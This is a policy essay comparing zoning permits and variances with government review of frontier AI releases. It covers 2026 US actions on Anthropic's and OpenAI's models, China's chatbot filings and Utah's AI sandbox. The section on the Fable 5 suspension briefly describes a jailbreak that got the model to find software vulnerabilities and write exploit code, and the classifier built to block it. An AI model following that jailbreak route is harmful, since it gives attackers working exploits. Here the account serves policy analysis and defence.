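# Would a Permit and Variance System for Frontier AI Deployment Work?

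## How zoning boards decide, and what an AI release would ask them to decide

Zoning is local law that controls what people may build on a piece of land and how they may use it. When a project does not fit the rules, its owner can usually take it to a small panel of appointed residents, who judge it on its own facts. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Developers have mostly decided for themselves when to release these models, though US officials reviewed some releases case by case in 2026. Whether a public body should rule on AI releases as a zoning board rules on buildings depends on what a board does and what an AI release would give it to decide.

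### The map, the code and the exceptions

New York City adopted the first American zoning ordinance in 1916. Zoning spread quickly once the U.S. Department of Commerce supplied a template, *A Standard State Zoning Enabling Act* (1926), which states could copy to give their cities the power to zone. The department counted 48 zoned cities and towns in September 1921 and at least 425 by January 1926.

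Under the template, a map divides the municipality into districts, and a written code lists the permitted uses of land in each district and limits such things as building height, yard size and the share of a lot that a building may cover. The rules may differ between districts but must be uniform for each class of building within a district. According to the department's commentary, the uniformity requirement gives owners notice that the town will treat everyone in the same class alike.

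An owner whose project meets the written rules is entitled to build it. In this process, called by-right or ministerial approval, officials compare the plans with the code and must issue the permit if the plans comply. The neighbours get no hearing. Lovelady explains in *Types of Development Decisions*, a University of North Carolina guide, that the hearing in effect took place earlier, when the council adopted the ordinance.

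A discretionary approval is one that a body may grant, refuse or attach conditions to after judging the particular case. One form is the special permit, for a use that the code itself allows in a district, but only after case-by-case review. A town might allow petrol stations in its commercial district only where the board finds the landscaping, signs and fencing adequate. The other form is the variance, which lets one parcel depart from a rule that would otherwise forbid the project, normally because the rule causes hardship.

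A board of adjustment or zoning board of appeals ("the board" from here on) decides variances. The same board often decides special permits, but in Newton, Massachusetts, the City Council grants them, and any housing of more than two units needs one, according to the City of Newton's *Special Permit FAQs*. Neither approval changes the zoning map. Only the elected council can rezone land, and in doing so it acts as a legislature, with broad freedom to approve or refuse a change.

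### One building, from application to court

Suppose a baker owns an empty corner lot in a residential district of a New York town and wants to build a bakery with a flat above it. She could build it by right in the commercial district, but her own district allows small food shops only by special permit from the zoning board. She also needs a variance, because her plans put one wall six feet from the side boundary and the code requires ten. The procedure that follows comes mostly from the New York Department of State's *Zoning Board of Appeals* (2005), a guide for board members.

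To request a variance, an owner must ordinarily apply to the town's zoning officer, be refused, and appeal to the board within 60 days. The baker can skip these steps because state law lets an applicant for a special permit go straight to the board for any variance from the code's dimensional rules. The board votes to set a hearing date, and a notice appears in a local newspaper at least five days before the hearing. Some places also mail notices to people nearby, as Newton does to abutters within 300 feet.

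At the hearing, the baker presents her drawings. The neighbour on the narrow side complains about oven fumes, another resident predicts parking trouble, and a third dislikes shops on principle. The board is supposed to weigh evidence rather than count objectors. In the procedure Lovelady describes, if the applicant has made her basic case and her opponents bring only complaints and general fears, the board must rule for her. Board members may draw on their own knowledge of the street if they put it on the record.

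The board has 62 days from the end of the hearing to decide, and a five-member board needs three votes in favour even if some members are absent. The Commerce Department's template required four of five. Any variance the board grants must be the smallest that gives adequate relief, so it might allow the wall at eight feet instead of six. It can also attach conditions, such as a fence or an exhaust vent on the street side.

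The board cannot restrict a variance to this baker, because a variance runs with the land and passes to whoever buys the building. Its conditions also cannot govern how the owner runs the business. One village board allowed a private school for children with learning disabilities on condition that it kept to set hours, enrolment and teacher-student ratios, and a court struck down all of those conditions.

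After the board files its decision, anyone with a sufficient stake has 30 days to challenge it in court. Nearby owners normally qualify. Residents a mile and a half from a proposed guest house did not, and a bakery that only feared competition would not either. The judge checks whether the record contains substantial evidence for the decision and whether the board explained its reasons. In one New York case, the court held the board's findings insufficient because they merely repeated the ordinance's wording. Newton estimates that an average special permit takes three to four months from application to the end of the hearing process, and a complex one takes six months or more.

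### The hardship tests

If the code had not allowed shops in the baker's district at all, she would have needed a kind of variance that is much harder to get. The Commerce Department's template let a board grant a variance if special conditions meant that enforcing the ordinance literally would cause "unnecessary hardship", as long as the result respected the public interest and the spirit of the ordinance. The drafters did not define hardship or any other term, because they thought definitions were "generally a source of danger".

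New York's highest court filled the gap in a case about a roller-skating rink. A man owned about five acres on a main road in the village of Lynbrook. The village had zoned the first 150 feet back from the road for commerce and the rest for homes, and he wanted to build a rink 240 feet wide and 434 feet deep across both zones. About 600 people objected, but the board granted a variance, partly because the rear of the land could be reached only across the front, and partly because setting the rink back would leave room for customers' cars.

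Judge Finch (1939), in *Matter of Otto v. Steinhilber*, annulled it. Before a board may find unnecessary hardship, he wrote, the record must show three things:

1. the land cannot yield a reasonable return if the owner uses it only for purposes allowed in the zone;
2. the owner's plight comes from unique circumstances and not from general conditions in the neighbourhood;
3. the new use will not alter the essential character of the locality.

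The rink's owner had shown, at most, that a variance would let him profit immediately from the whole tract. The record did not rule out that other owners along the road had awkward back lots too. Finch held that if this was a hardship, the legislation was at fault, and piecemeal exemptions were the wrong way to fix it.

New York later wrote these tests into statute and added a fourth, that the owner must not have created the hardship (New York State Senate, *Permitted action by board of appeals*). The applicant must prove the lack of return with financial evidence for every use the zone permits; a lower sale price or a smaller profit is not enough. The Town of Kittery, Maine, lists nearly the same four tests in *What is an "Undue Hardship?"*

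All four apply to a use variance, which permits a purpose that the zone forbids. An area variance concerns only dimensions, like the baker's side wall, and the test is looser. The board weighs the benefit to the applicant against the harm to the neighbourhood. It considers whether the change would be undesirable or substantial, whether the applicant has another feasible way to get what she wants, what the physical effects would be, and whether she caused the difficulty herself. The last factor counts against her but doesn't decide the case. Studies of how often boards grant variances can show how closely they follow these tests in practice.

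### What happens when a company releases a model

Local boards already rule on data centres, the buildings that house AI hardware. Fairfax County, Virginia, for example, requires a discretionary permit for data centres above certain floor areas, according to the American Planning Association's *Managing AI Build-Out in a Winner-Take-Most World*. These rulings concern the buildings, not AI models.

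A developer trains a model by feeding a program enormous quantities of data and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program performs well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The developer then adds safeguards to stop users from getting dangerous help, such as further training to refuse certain requests or filters that block them. Some users will look for a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing these safeguards.

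Deployment means making the model available for use. In a limited preview, the developer gives access to a few chosen organisations. With general availability, anyone can use the model through the developer's service, while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights. Developers usually release updated versions after launch.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 went through most of these stages. The company first gave only a handful of organisations access to one model, which it judged too disruptive for any existing safeguards. Less than three months later, it launched a public version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 9 June 2026). By 1 September it had released an update, Fable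 5.1, but its counterpart, Mythos 5.1, remained limited to vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Version 5.2 of both followed on 9 November.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so everyone may use it. Organisations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical work must apply through a verification programme. After the June launch, Anthropic suspended access to both products and later restored it. A company can do this only while it keeps the weights to itself, because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

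### What a permit could attach to

Zoning approval clearly applies to a building or a use on a particular parcel, but approval of an AI release could apply to any of at least five things.

| The permit attaches to | What the board would approve | What a variance would allow |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | A company's fitness to train or release frontier models | A company without some required qualification, such as a security standard, to go ahead anyway |
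| The model | One set of trained weights | Release of a model above a fixed limit on, for example, hacking ability |
| The safeguards | A model together with specified protections | Release with one protection missing or weakened |
| A use | A kind of work, such as searching software for flaws | A kind of work that the rules forbid |
| A customer | An organisation, or a class of them | Access for an organisation outside the approved class |

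The result depends on whether a board approves models, safeguards or customers. Fable and Mythos share their weights, so a board that approved models would make one decision about them, while a board that approved safeguards would make two. A board that approved customers would take over the vetting that Anthropic now does itself.

Lawmakers have mostly attached duties to the model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares several of their definitions. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, and its broader definition covered dangerous models even if they were released with safeguards. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training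 cost above $100 million.

The California bill also addressed a question any permit system would face, which is when an update becomes a new project. A modified version of a covered model counted as covered in its own right only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Without a similar threshold, a board would have to either rehear every update or let one approval cover models its members never examined. Fable went through two updates in five months, while Newton needs three to four months for an average building.

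Zoning law fits some of these units badly. A permit for a developer or customer depends on who holds it, but a New York board must ignore the holder's identity when it grants a variance. Conditions on monitoring users or responding to jailbreaks would regulate how the business operates, which the court forbade in the school case. A legislature could let an AI board consider the holder and regulate operations, but the board's work would then be closer to supervising a company than to approving a structure, as a zoning board does. A permit for a use is the closest match to zoning's special permit.

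The variance fits even less well. It is an exception to a written rule, so where no published limits exist, every release is simply a discretionary approval. Where limits do exist, nearly every applicant would fail the tests for a use variance. A rule that bars models above some level of hacking ability affects all leading developers in the same way, so the hardship is not unique. The hardship is also self-created, because a model's abilities come from the company's own training, whereas a lot is swampy by nature. A developer with older products on sale would also struggle to prove that the permitted ones yield no reasonable return.

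The balancing test for area variances would carry over more easily. A board could weigh the benefit to researchers of a model with a weaker biology filter against the danger of releasing it, look for another way to serve them, and grant the smallest exception that meets their need, perhaps access for a few laboratories instead of the public. But zoning relies on distance from a property to decide who should be notified and who may appeal, and distance would not identify the people affected by a model available over the internet.

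The Commerce Department's drafters also warned that a builder who stands to gain thousands of dollars from an illegal building will gladly pay a few hundred in fines, so officials need the power to stop construction before the building goes up. Officials could still order a company to shut off access to a hosted model after its release, but with open weights they would have to act before publication.

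## Where AI models have already needed case-by-case approval

In June 2026, the US government forced a company to shut off a hosted model, ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI releases. Later that month, officials decided customer by customer who could use a new model from OpenAI. China's internet regulator has kept a list of permitted chatbots since 2023.

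### From the Mythos alarm to an executive order

In early April 2026, Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit software flaws without human help. At first, only a few organisations, including Apple and NVIDIA, got access, through Project Glasswing, so that they could harden their software against AI attacks. Glasswing prompted the White House to rethink its policy on AI regulation, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

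Until then the administration had mostly been removing rules. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. He was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had tried in March 2026 to limit military use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The White House responded by banning the military from using them at all.

By early May the White House was weighing an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans. One option was a formal government review, but some officials preferred to let the government see each model first without the power to block it. The order came out after weeks of delay, with a shorter review window than in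 an earlier draft.

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

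In the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. Breaking Defense (2026) mistakenly described them as the 30 days before publication. The order sets no length for the next stage, when only the partners have the model. It also has no provision for what happens if officials conclude that a model is dangerous.

Trump stated in section 3(c) of the order that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 5(c) gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA director about its model cannot sue under it.

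Before the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to see major models before and after release. The order added the NSA and a secret threshold, and it gave officials a say in who gets a model first. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress, says a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers don't take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short.

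### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. In the weeks before, it worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards.

Three days later, on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios. The department ordered the company to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

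Lutnick used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. American export rules have long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. This is probably why an export directive could apply to engineers in Anthropic's own offices.

The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The evidence came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic maintained that weaker public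 models could do the same.

The company complied but objected to the standard, arguing that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

Two weeks of joint work followed. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials could approve its small group of users by name. Fable had hundreds of millions of potential users, so its return depended on its safeguards.

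Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones, which the company trained to catch the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier stops that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

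Anthropic also promised to give designated officials expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help with the testing. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. A zoning board would write such requirements into its decision as conditions, where a neighbour or a judge could read them. Anthropic presented its promises as its own commitments, some of which predate the dispute, and outsiders cannot tell whether any of them was a condition of Fable's return.

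The episode also showed that there was no shared measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. A scale like this could give officials a public basis for acting, which they lacked in June.

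### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI was preparing to release its own model, GPT-5.6, during the suspension. A source told Axios that the company had been discussing the model with the administration since before Anthropic shut Fable off, and White House officials had been able to preview its abilities. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the launch with Lutnick. News broke the next day that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

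Officials reportedly considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as the models they had just restricted, but OpenAI judged it less alarming. The company rated all three models in the series as high-capability for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but below its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Quartz (2026). In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the flagship, called Sol, found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also spent 700,000 hours of processor time attacking its own safeguards and planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch. CAISI was also reviewing the models.

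OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June. It sent the government the names of the customers it wanted to include, and officials approved about 20, one by one. The Next Web (2026) called this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list, and said it went beyond the review that the June order had set up.

The order gives officials a role in selecting partners for early access, but it does not mention limiting a launch to those partners. No framework existed yet, and agencies had until 1 August to write one. Technology executives complained that conflicting directives from the White House and the Commerce Department had made the rules opaque and unpredictable, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026).

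Altman told employees in a memo that customer-by-customer approval was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI argued publicly that withholding strong tools from cyber defenders leaves critical infrastructure more exposed. It still complied with the request, two weeks after the Commerce Department had shut down its main rival's best products. The government then cleared the wider launch, and GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Google also gave officials early access to its technology, according to *Fortune* reporter Forlini (2026).

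Anthropic released its models and had to withdraw them three days later under a legal order. OpenAI held back before launch, at a request with no published legal basis, so its ordinary customers did not lose access to anything they already had. This contrast gives other companies good reason to talk to Washington early.

### The framework nobody can read

A White House official told reporters that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies. The White House said it had no plans to publish it.

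The public knows about the framework through people briefed at those meetings. In the version they described to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model is closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights to itself, and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review. During the 30 days, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

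The framework expressly exempts open models from any restriction once a developer has released them. This is the only kind of release that no later order can undo. The exemption may reflect how the government's tools work. Commerce could stop Fable with one letter because Anthropic ran every copy.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Companies that wanted to become trusted partners could not work out how the administration chose partners, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

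This secrecy makes it hard to tell how much government review shaped the releases from October to December. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company does its own vetting for that model, which suggests but doesn't prove that officials no longer approve each customer as they did in June. Officials may still test models before launch, and neither they nor the companies have to announce it.

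Responsibility for the policy moved again in the autumn. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its job includes reconciling Cabinet factions that disagree sharply about AI (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). By 16 October it had started work, with a 120-day deadline that falls in February 2027, and had told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Since April, the Commerce Department, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and now this task force have each had a leading role in the process.

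### Voluntary review or a licence by another name?

The White House maintains that it does not approve releases. Section 3(c) supports this, and so does the stated view of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026), he praised joint testing with the companies on 1 October but warned against direct government control. He said that once the government enters a field, it tends to want "to adjust the dials directly", and that the habit is hard to reverse.

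Critics on both left and right think officials were already controlling the release of AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on 26 June. Its author had predicted that the order would create an involuntary preapproval regime, and he cited the Fable shutdown and the limits on GPT-5.6 as proof. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the August framework as voluntary "in name only". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that the government can suspend a company's flagship product with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen, and calls for Congress to settle the matter.

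The critics are right about June, when OpenAI needed official consent for each preview customer and Anthropic needed it to put its models back on sale. Both requirements worked like permits, because the company could not act until an official agreed. The evidence is weaker for the period after August. Joining the framework is optional, it covers only closed models at the frontier, and developers of less advanced systems seem likely to fall outside it. Whether it is optional in practice would be tested if a leading developer refused the review and launched anyway. The Commerce Department could respond with another letter like the one of 12 June, and a company's lawyers would have to assume that it might.

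### How China's registration became approval

Chinese administrative law distinguishes a licence, without which an activity is illegal, from a filing (*bei'an*), which puts information on record with an agency. China's controls on chatbots began as a filing. Under rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, a company whose algorithm could influence public opinion had to send details to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. The CAC then had 30 working days to issue a filing number if the papers were complete. If they were not, it had to refuse and explain why, and the rule listed no other ground for refusal.

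In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect that August. They apply to services open to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal business use. Providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include almost any general chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms.

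An April draft of the measures had required both steps before launch. The final version dropped the word "before", but the regulator still required them before launch in practice. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, once the first group of companies had official approval.

The assessment mainly covers what a chatbot writes. A February 2024 technical document, replaced by a national standard in November 2025, lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, samples at least 1,000 of them and must get acceptable answers to 90%. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. The document caps refusals of legitimate questions at 5%, so that developers cannot pass by making a model refuse everything.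 The company sends its results to the provincial internet office, which runs its own tests and passes the file to the CAC in Beijing.

By the end of 2024 the CAC had listed 302 services. Developers who build an application on a listed model can complete a simpler registration with the local office, and 105 applications did so that year. The full process is slower and less predictable than the written rules imply. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in July 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers for advice, guessed at what to change and passed on its second attempt. The process took months.

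China began approving chatbots case by case without its legislature passing a licensing law. A service could not safely open without a filing number, and officials could withhold the number until the chatbot's answers satisfied them, so the number worked as a permit. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that pre-release vetting could lead to a similar system in the United States. If government approval is all that keeps a company from its revenue, the institute reasons, the government can demand concessions, first ones that serve the public and later ones that restrict speech.

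This is an advocate's forecast, and the two countries differ in important ways. China reviews political speech on thousands of ordinary topics, while the American order concerns hacking. American companies can also publish their complaints, as Anthropic did within hours of receiving the letter. But the American order starts from a similar position to China's 2022 rule, in that the company submits something and officials have no stated power to refuse it.

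### The two countries compared

The American government used two instruments with different rules, so the table gives each its own column. The request that limited GPT-5.6 fits neither, because officials never published a legal basis for it.

| | US voluntary review | US export-control directive | China's filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The NSA director decides which models are covered; officials from several agencies review them | The Commerce Department | Provincial internet offices, then the CAC |
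| Criteria | A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework | None published | A published list of risks, with pass marks |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days of access before trusted partners get the model | None; the controls on Fable lasted 18 days | 30 working days for the algorithm filing on paper; months in one reported case |
| Reasons | No duty to give any | A letter without specifics | A duty to explain a refusal over incomplete papers; unclear reasons in one reported case |
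| Appeal | No enforceable rights under the order | Very limited access to courts | None in the measures themselves; general administrative law offers review in principle |

China does better than the United States on published criteria. Chinese developers can read the list of risks and rehearse the test, while American developers cannot read the benchmark used to decide whether their models are covered. One argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that attackers could learn what to aim for from a public hacking benchmark. That argument seems weaker for hiding the definitions, the length of each stage or the method for choosing partners. Chinese decisions are still not fully predictable, despite the published pass marks, because officials also run their own tests.

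The American reviews were much faster. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 in 13 days and released Fable in 18, though no published rule required them to hurry. Both developers were among the country's most prominent companies, and the chief executive of one could speak directly to the commerce secretary. The June cases are therefore weak evidence of how long a smaller developer would wait.

A company refused approval has little recourse in either country. In the United States, most Commerce Department export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review. If the June directive rested on that act, Anthropic could have appealed within the department or brought a constitutional claim in court, but it could not have asked a judge to check whether the evidence supported the decision. The baker in a New York town can ask a judge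 to check this if the zoning board refuses to allow her side wall.

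## The case for permits and variances

Officials improvised the American reviews of June 2026 without published criteria or a settled procedure. A better-run system could still judge releases one at a time. The argument for doing so is that frontier models differ from one another and change faster than legislators can write rules for them.

The thresholds lawmakers have tried so far show the difficulty of regulating with general rules. A rule triggered by the computing used in training covers a large but harmless model and misses a small one that is good at hacking. A rule based on hacking ability would treat Fable and Mythos alike, despite their different safeguards and customers. A reviewer who looks at the model, its safeguards and its intended users can set different conditions for each product.

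### When judging each case is cheaper

Judging cases individually takes time and money, and Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, worked out when it is worth the expense. Kaplow distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a judge or official settles afterwards by applying them to what someone did. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Legislators must study roads and accidents before they write the speed limit. Under the ban on excessive speed, a court has to do that work for each driver, and drivers have to guess what the court will decide.

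A rule costs more to write than a standard but less to apply. Suppose the rule costs F to write, and deciding each case costs r under the rule and s under the standard, counting the time of officials, companies and their lawyers. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases exceeds F / (s − r). With invented figures, if a rule for AI releases cost $10 million to write and cut the cost of each decision from $600,000 to $100,000, it would recover its cost after 20 releases. If there were five kinds of release and each needed its own $10 million rule, recovering the cost of all five rules would take 20 releases of each kind, or 100 in all. If the technology changed so fast that the rules lasted only a year, all 100 would have to come within that year.

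Standards suit rare and varied conduct better than detailed rules do, because most of the effort of writing such rules would go into situations that never arise.

Kaplow also points out that how detailed a law is and when officials fill in its content are separate choices. A rule can be as detailed as any judge's reasoning if someone works out the details beforehand. The case for discretion therefore has to rest on how much work that takes, rather than on the common argument that rules are crude and judgement is subtle.

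An AI permit would differ from Kaplow's standard because an official would decide before the developer acts. The developer would not have to guess how a court will rule later, but it would have to wait for the official's decision.

Releases of frontier models fit the conditions for discretion fairly well. A few companies make them, perhaps a few dozen times a year counting updates, and Mythos Preview could exploit software flaws without human help before anyone had written a rule for such a model. Customer approvals fit them much less well. Officials approved about 20 customers for GPT-5.6 one by one, but a business seeking ordinary access resembles thousands of others, so a written list of qualifications would take less work.

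The argument also weakens over time. As releases multiply and officials learn what to look for, a rule becomes easier to write and covers more cases. Precedent can weaken the argument too, because if officials follow their earlier decisions, the first few cases set the rule for later ones.

### The variance as a safety valve

The first American zoners also started with a crude rule and relied on exceptions. New York City's ordinance of 1916 ran to about seven pages, for a city of more than five million people and nearly 300 square miles. Its drafters knew they could not foresee every odd lot, so they borrowed a device from the city's building code of 1862, which let officials modify the requirements in special cases. *A Survey of Experience with Zoning Variances* (Owens and Brueggemann, 2004) describes variances as a "safety valve" for circumstances that nobody anticipated. They also protected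 the ordinance itself. Without them, a court faced with an absurd result on one parcel might have struck down the whole scheme, and the city would have had to amend its code constantly.

Diane Sykes, then a justice of Wisconsin's Supreme Court, called the variance an "escape valve" from unduly rigid controls, as Marquette University's *Sykes in the Classroom* (2026) recounts. A legislature could likewise adopt a short AI rule now and correct it through exceptions as unusual cases appear.

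If zoning codes go out of date, older ones should need more exceptions, and some evidence fits this theory. Owens and Brueggemann surveyed North Carolina's cities and counties, where boards had considered 1,806 variance requests in a year. Places that had adopted zoning before 1960 granted 82% of requests, while those that had adopted it since 2000 granted 57%. But boards may also grow lax with age, and the survey data can't show which explanation is right.

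*Participation and Rules* (1986), a case study of piecemeal zoning changes, defends the boards as "neither lawless nor ineffective". The boards mostly handled minor requests and usually granted them unless local people objected. They refused more often when a project clashed with its surroundings. This is a sensible way to settle disputes between neighbours, although under the statutes boards are supposed to apply legal tests rather than defer to local opinion. Infranca and Farr, in *Variances*, found that Boston's board paid little attention to those tests. They still consider its decisions useful, because frequent requests for the same exception show reformers which zoning rules are too strict.

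Discretion also lets a government bargain. Local governments adopted flexible zoning partly to extract benefits from new development, according to *Decoding Land Use Discretion* (Infranca, 2025). An AI reviewer could similarly ask a developer to fund safety testing or give hospitals early access to its defensive tools.

### Waivers already on offer

Utah has the most developed system of individual exceptions for AI. Under a regulatory mitigation agreement, the state adjusts how a rule applies to one company while the company tests a product. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, the applicant must show that it has the technical skill and money to run the test, and that the benefits to consumers outweigh the risks. It must also have a practical plan for spotting and limiting harm, and limit the trial's size and length to suit the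 risk. The agreement specifies which rule the state is adjusting, who may use the product, what the company must tell users and what it must report. A test lasts up to 12 months, with two possible extensions of 12 months each, and the state can end it at any time.

The first three agreements, according to the National Law Review, went to ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers; Dentacor, for help diagnosing dental conditions; and Doctronic, for renewing prescriptions. Doctronic signed in January 2026. Its AI can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. For the first 250 patients, a physician must review the AI's output and approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

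A general rule written in 2025 could hardly have included a list of 192 drugs and a checkpoint at 250 patients, because nobody had yet run such a service. The test also produced information useful for writing rules. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own, so the state began an independent review. In May officials considered also requiring access to the patient's existing health record, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

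In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) promised to involve the board more in vetting and oversight. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the board wanted the pilot halted. Instead the programme grew, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October Legion, Nolla and August AI also had pilots.

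On 24 November Utah posted draft general rules for clinical AI. The draft sorts systems into those that only assist a clinician, those that act under an approved written protocol before a clinician reviews the action, and those that diagnose or prescribe without meaningful review, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Legislators would consider it in 2027. Utah used waivers to learn what a rule should contain and then began to write one, which is roughly the approach Kaplow's argument supports for a new activity.

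Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version in September 2025. U.S. Congress' *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would let a company ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy to temporarily waive federal agency rules that stand in the way of an AI product. The company would have to name each rule, describe the foreseeable risks and explain how the benefits outweigh them. The agency responsible for the rule would have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, the office's director would presume that it did not object. An agency that refused would have to explain why neither partial approval nor added safeguards would be enough, and the director could overrule it on appeal.

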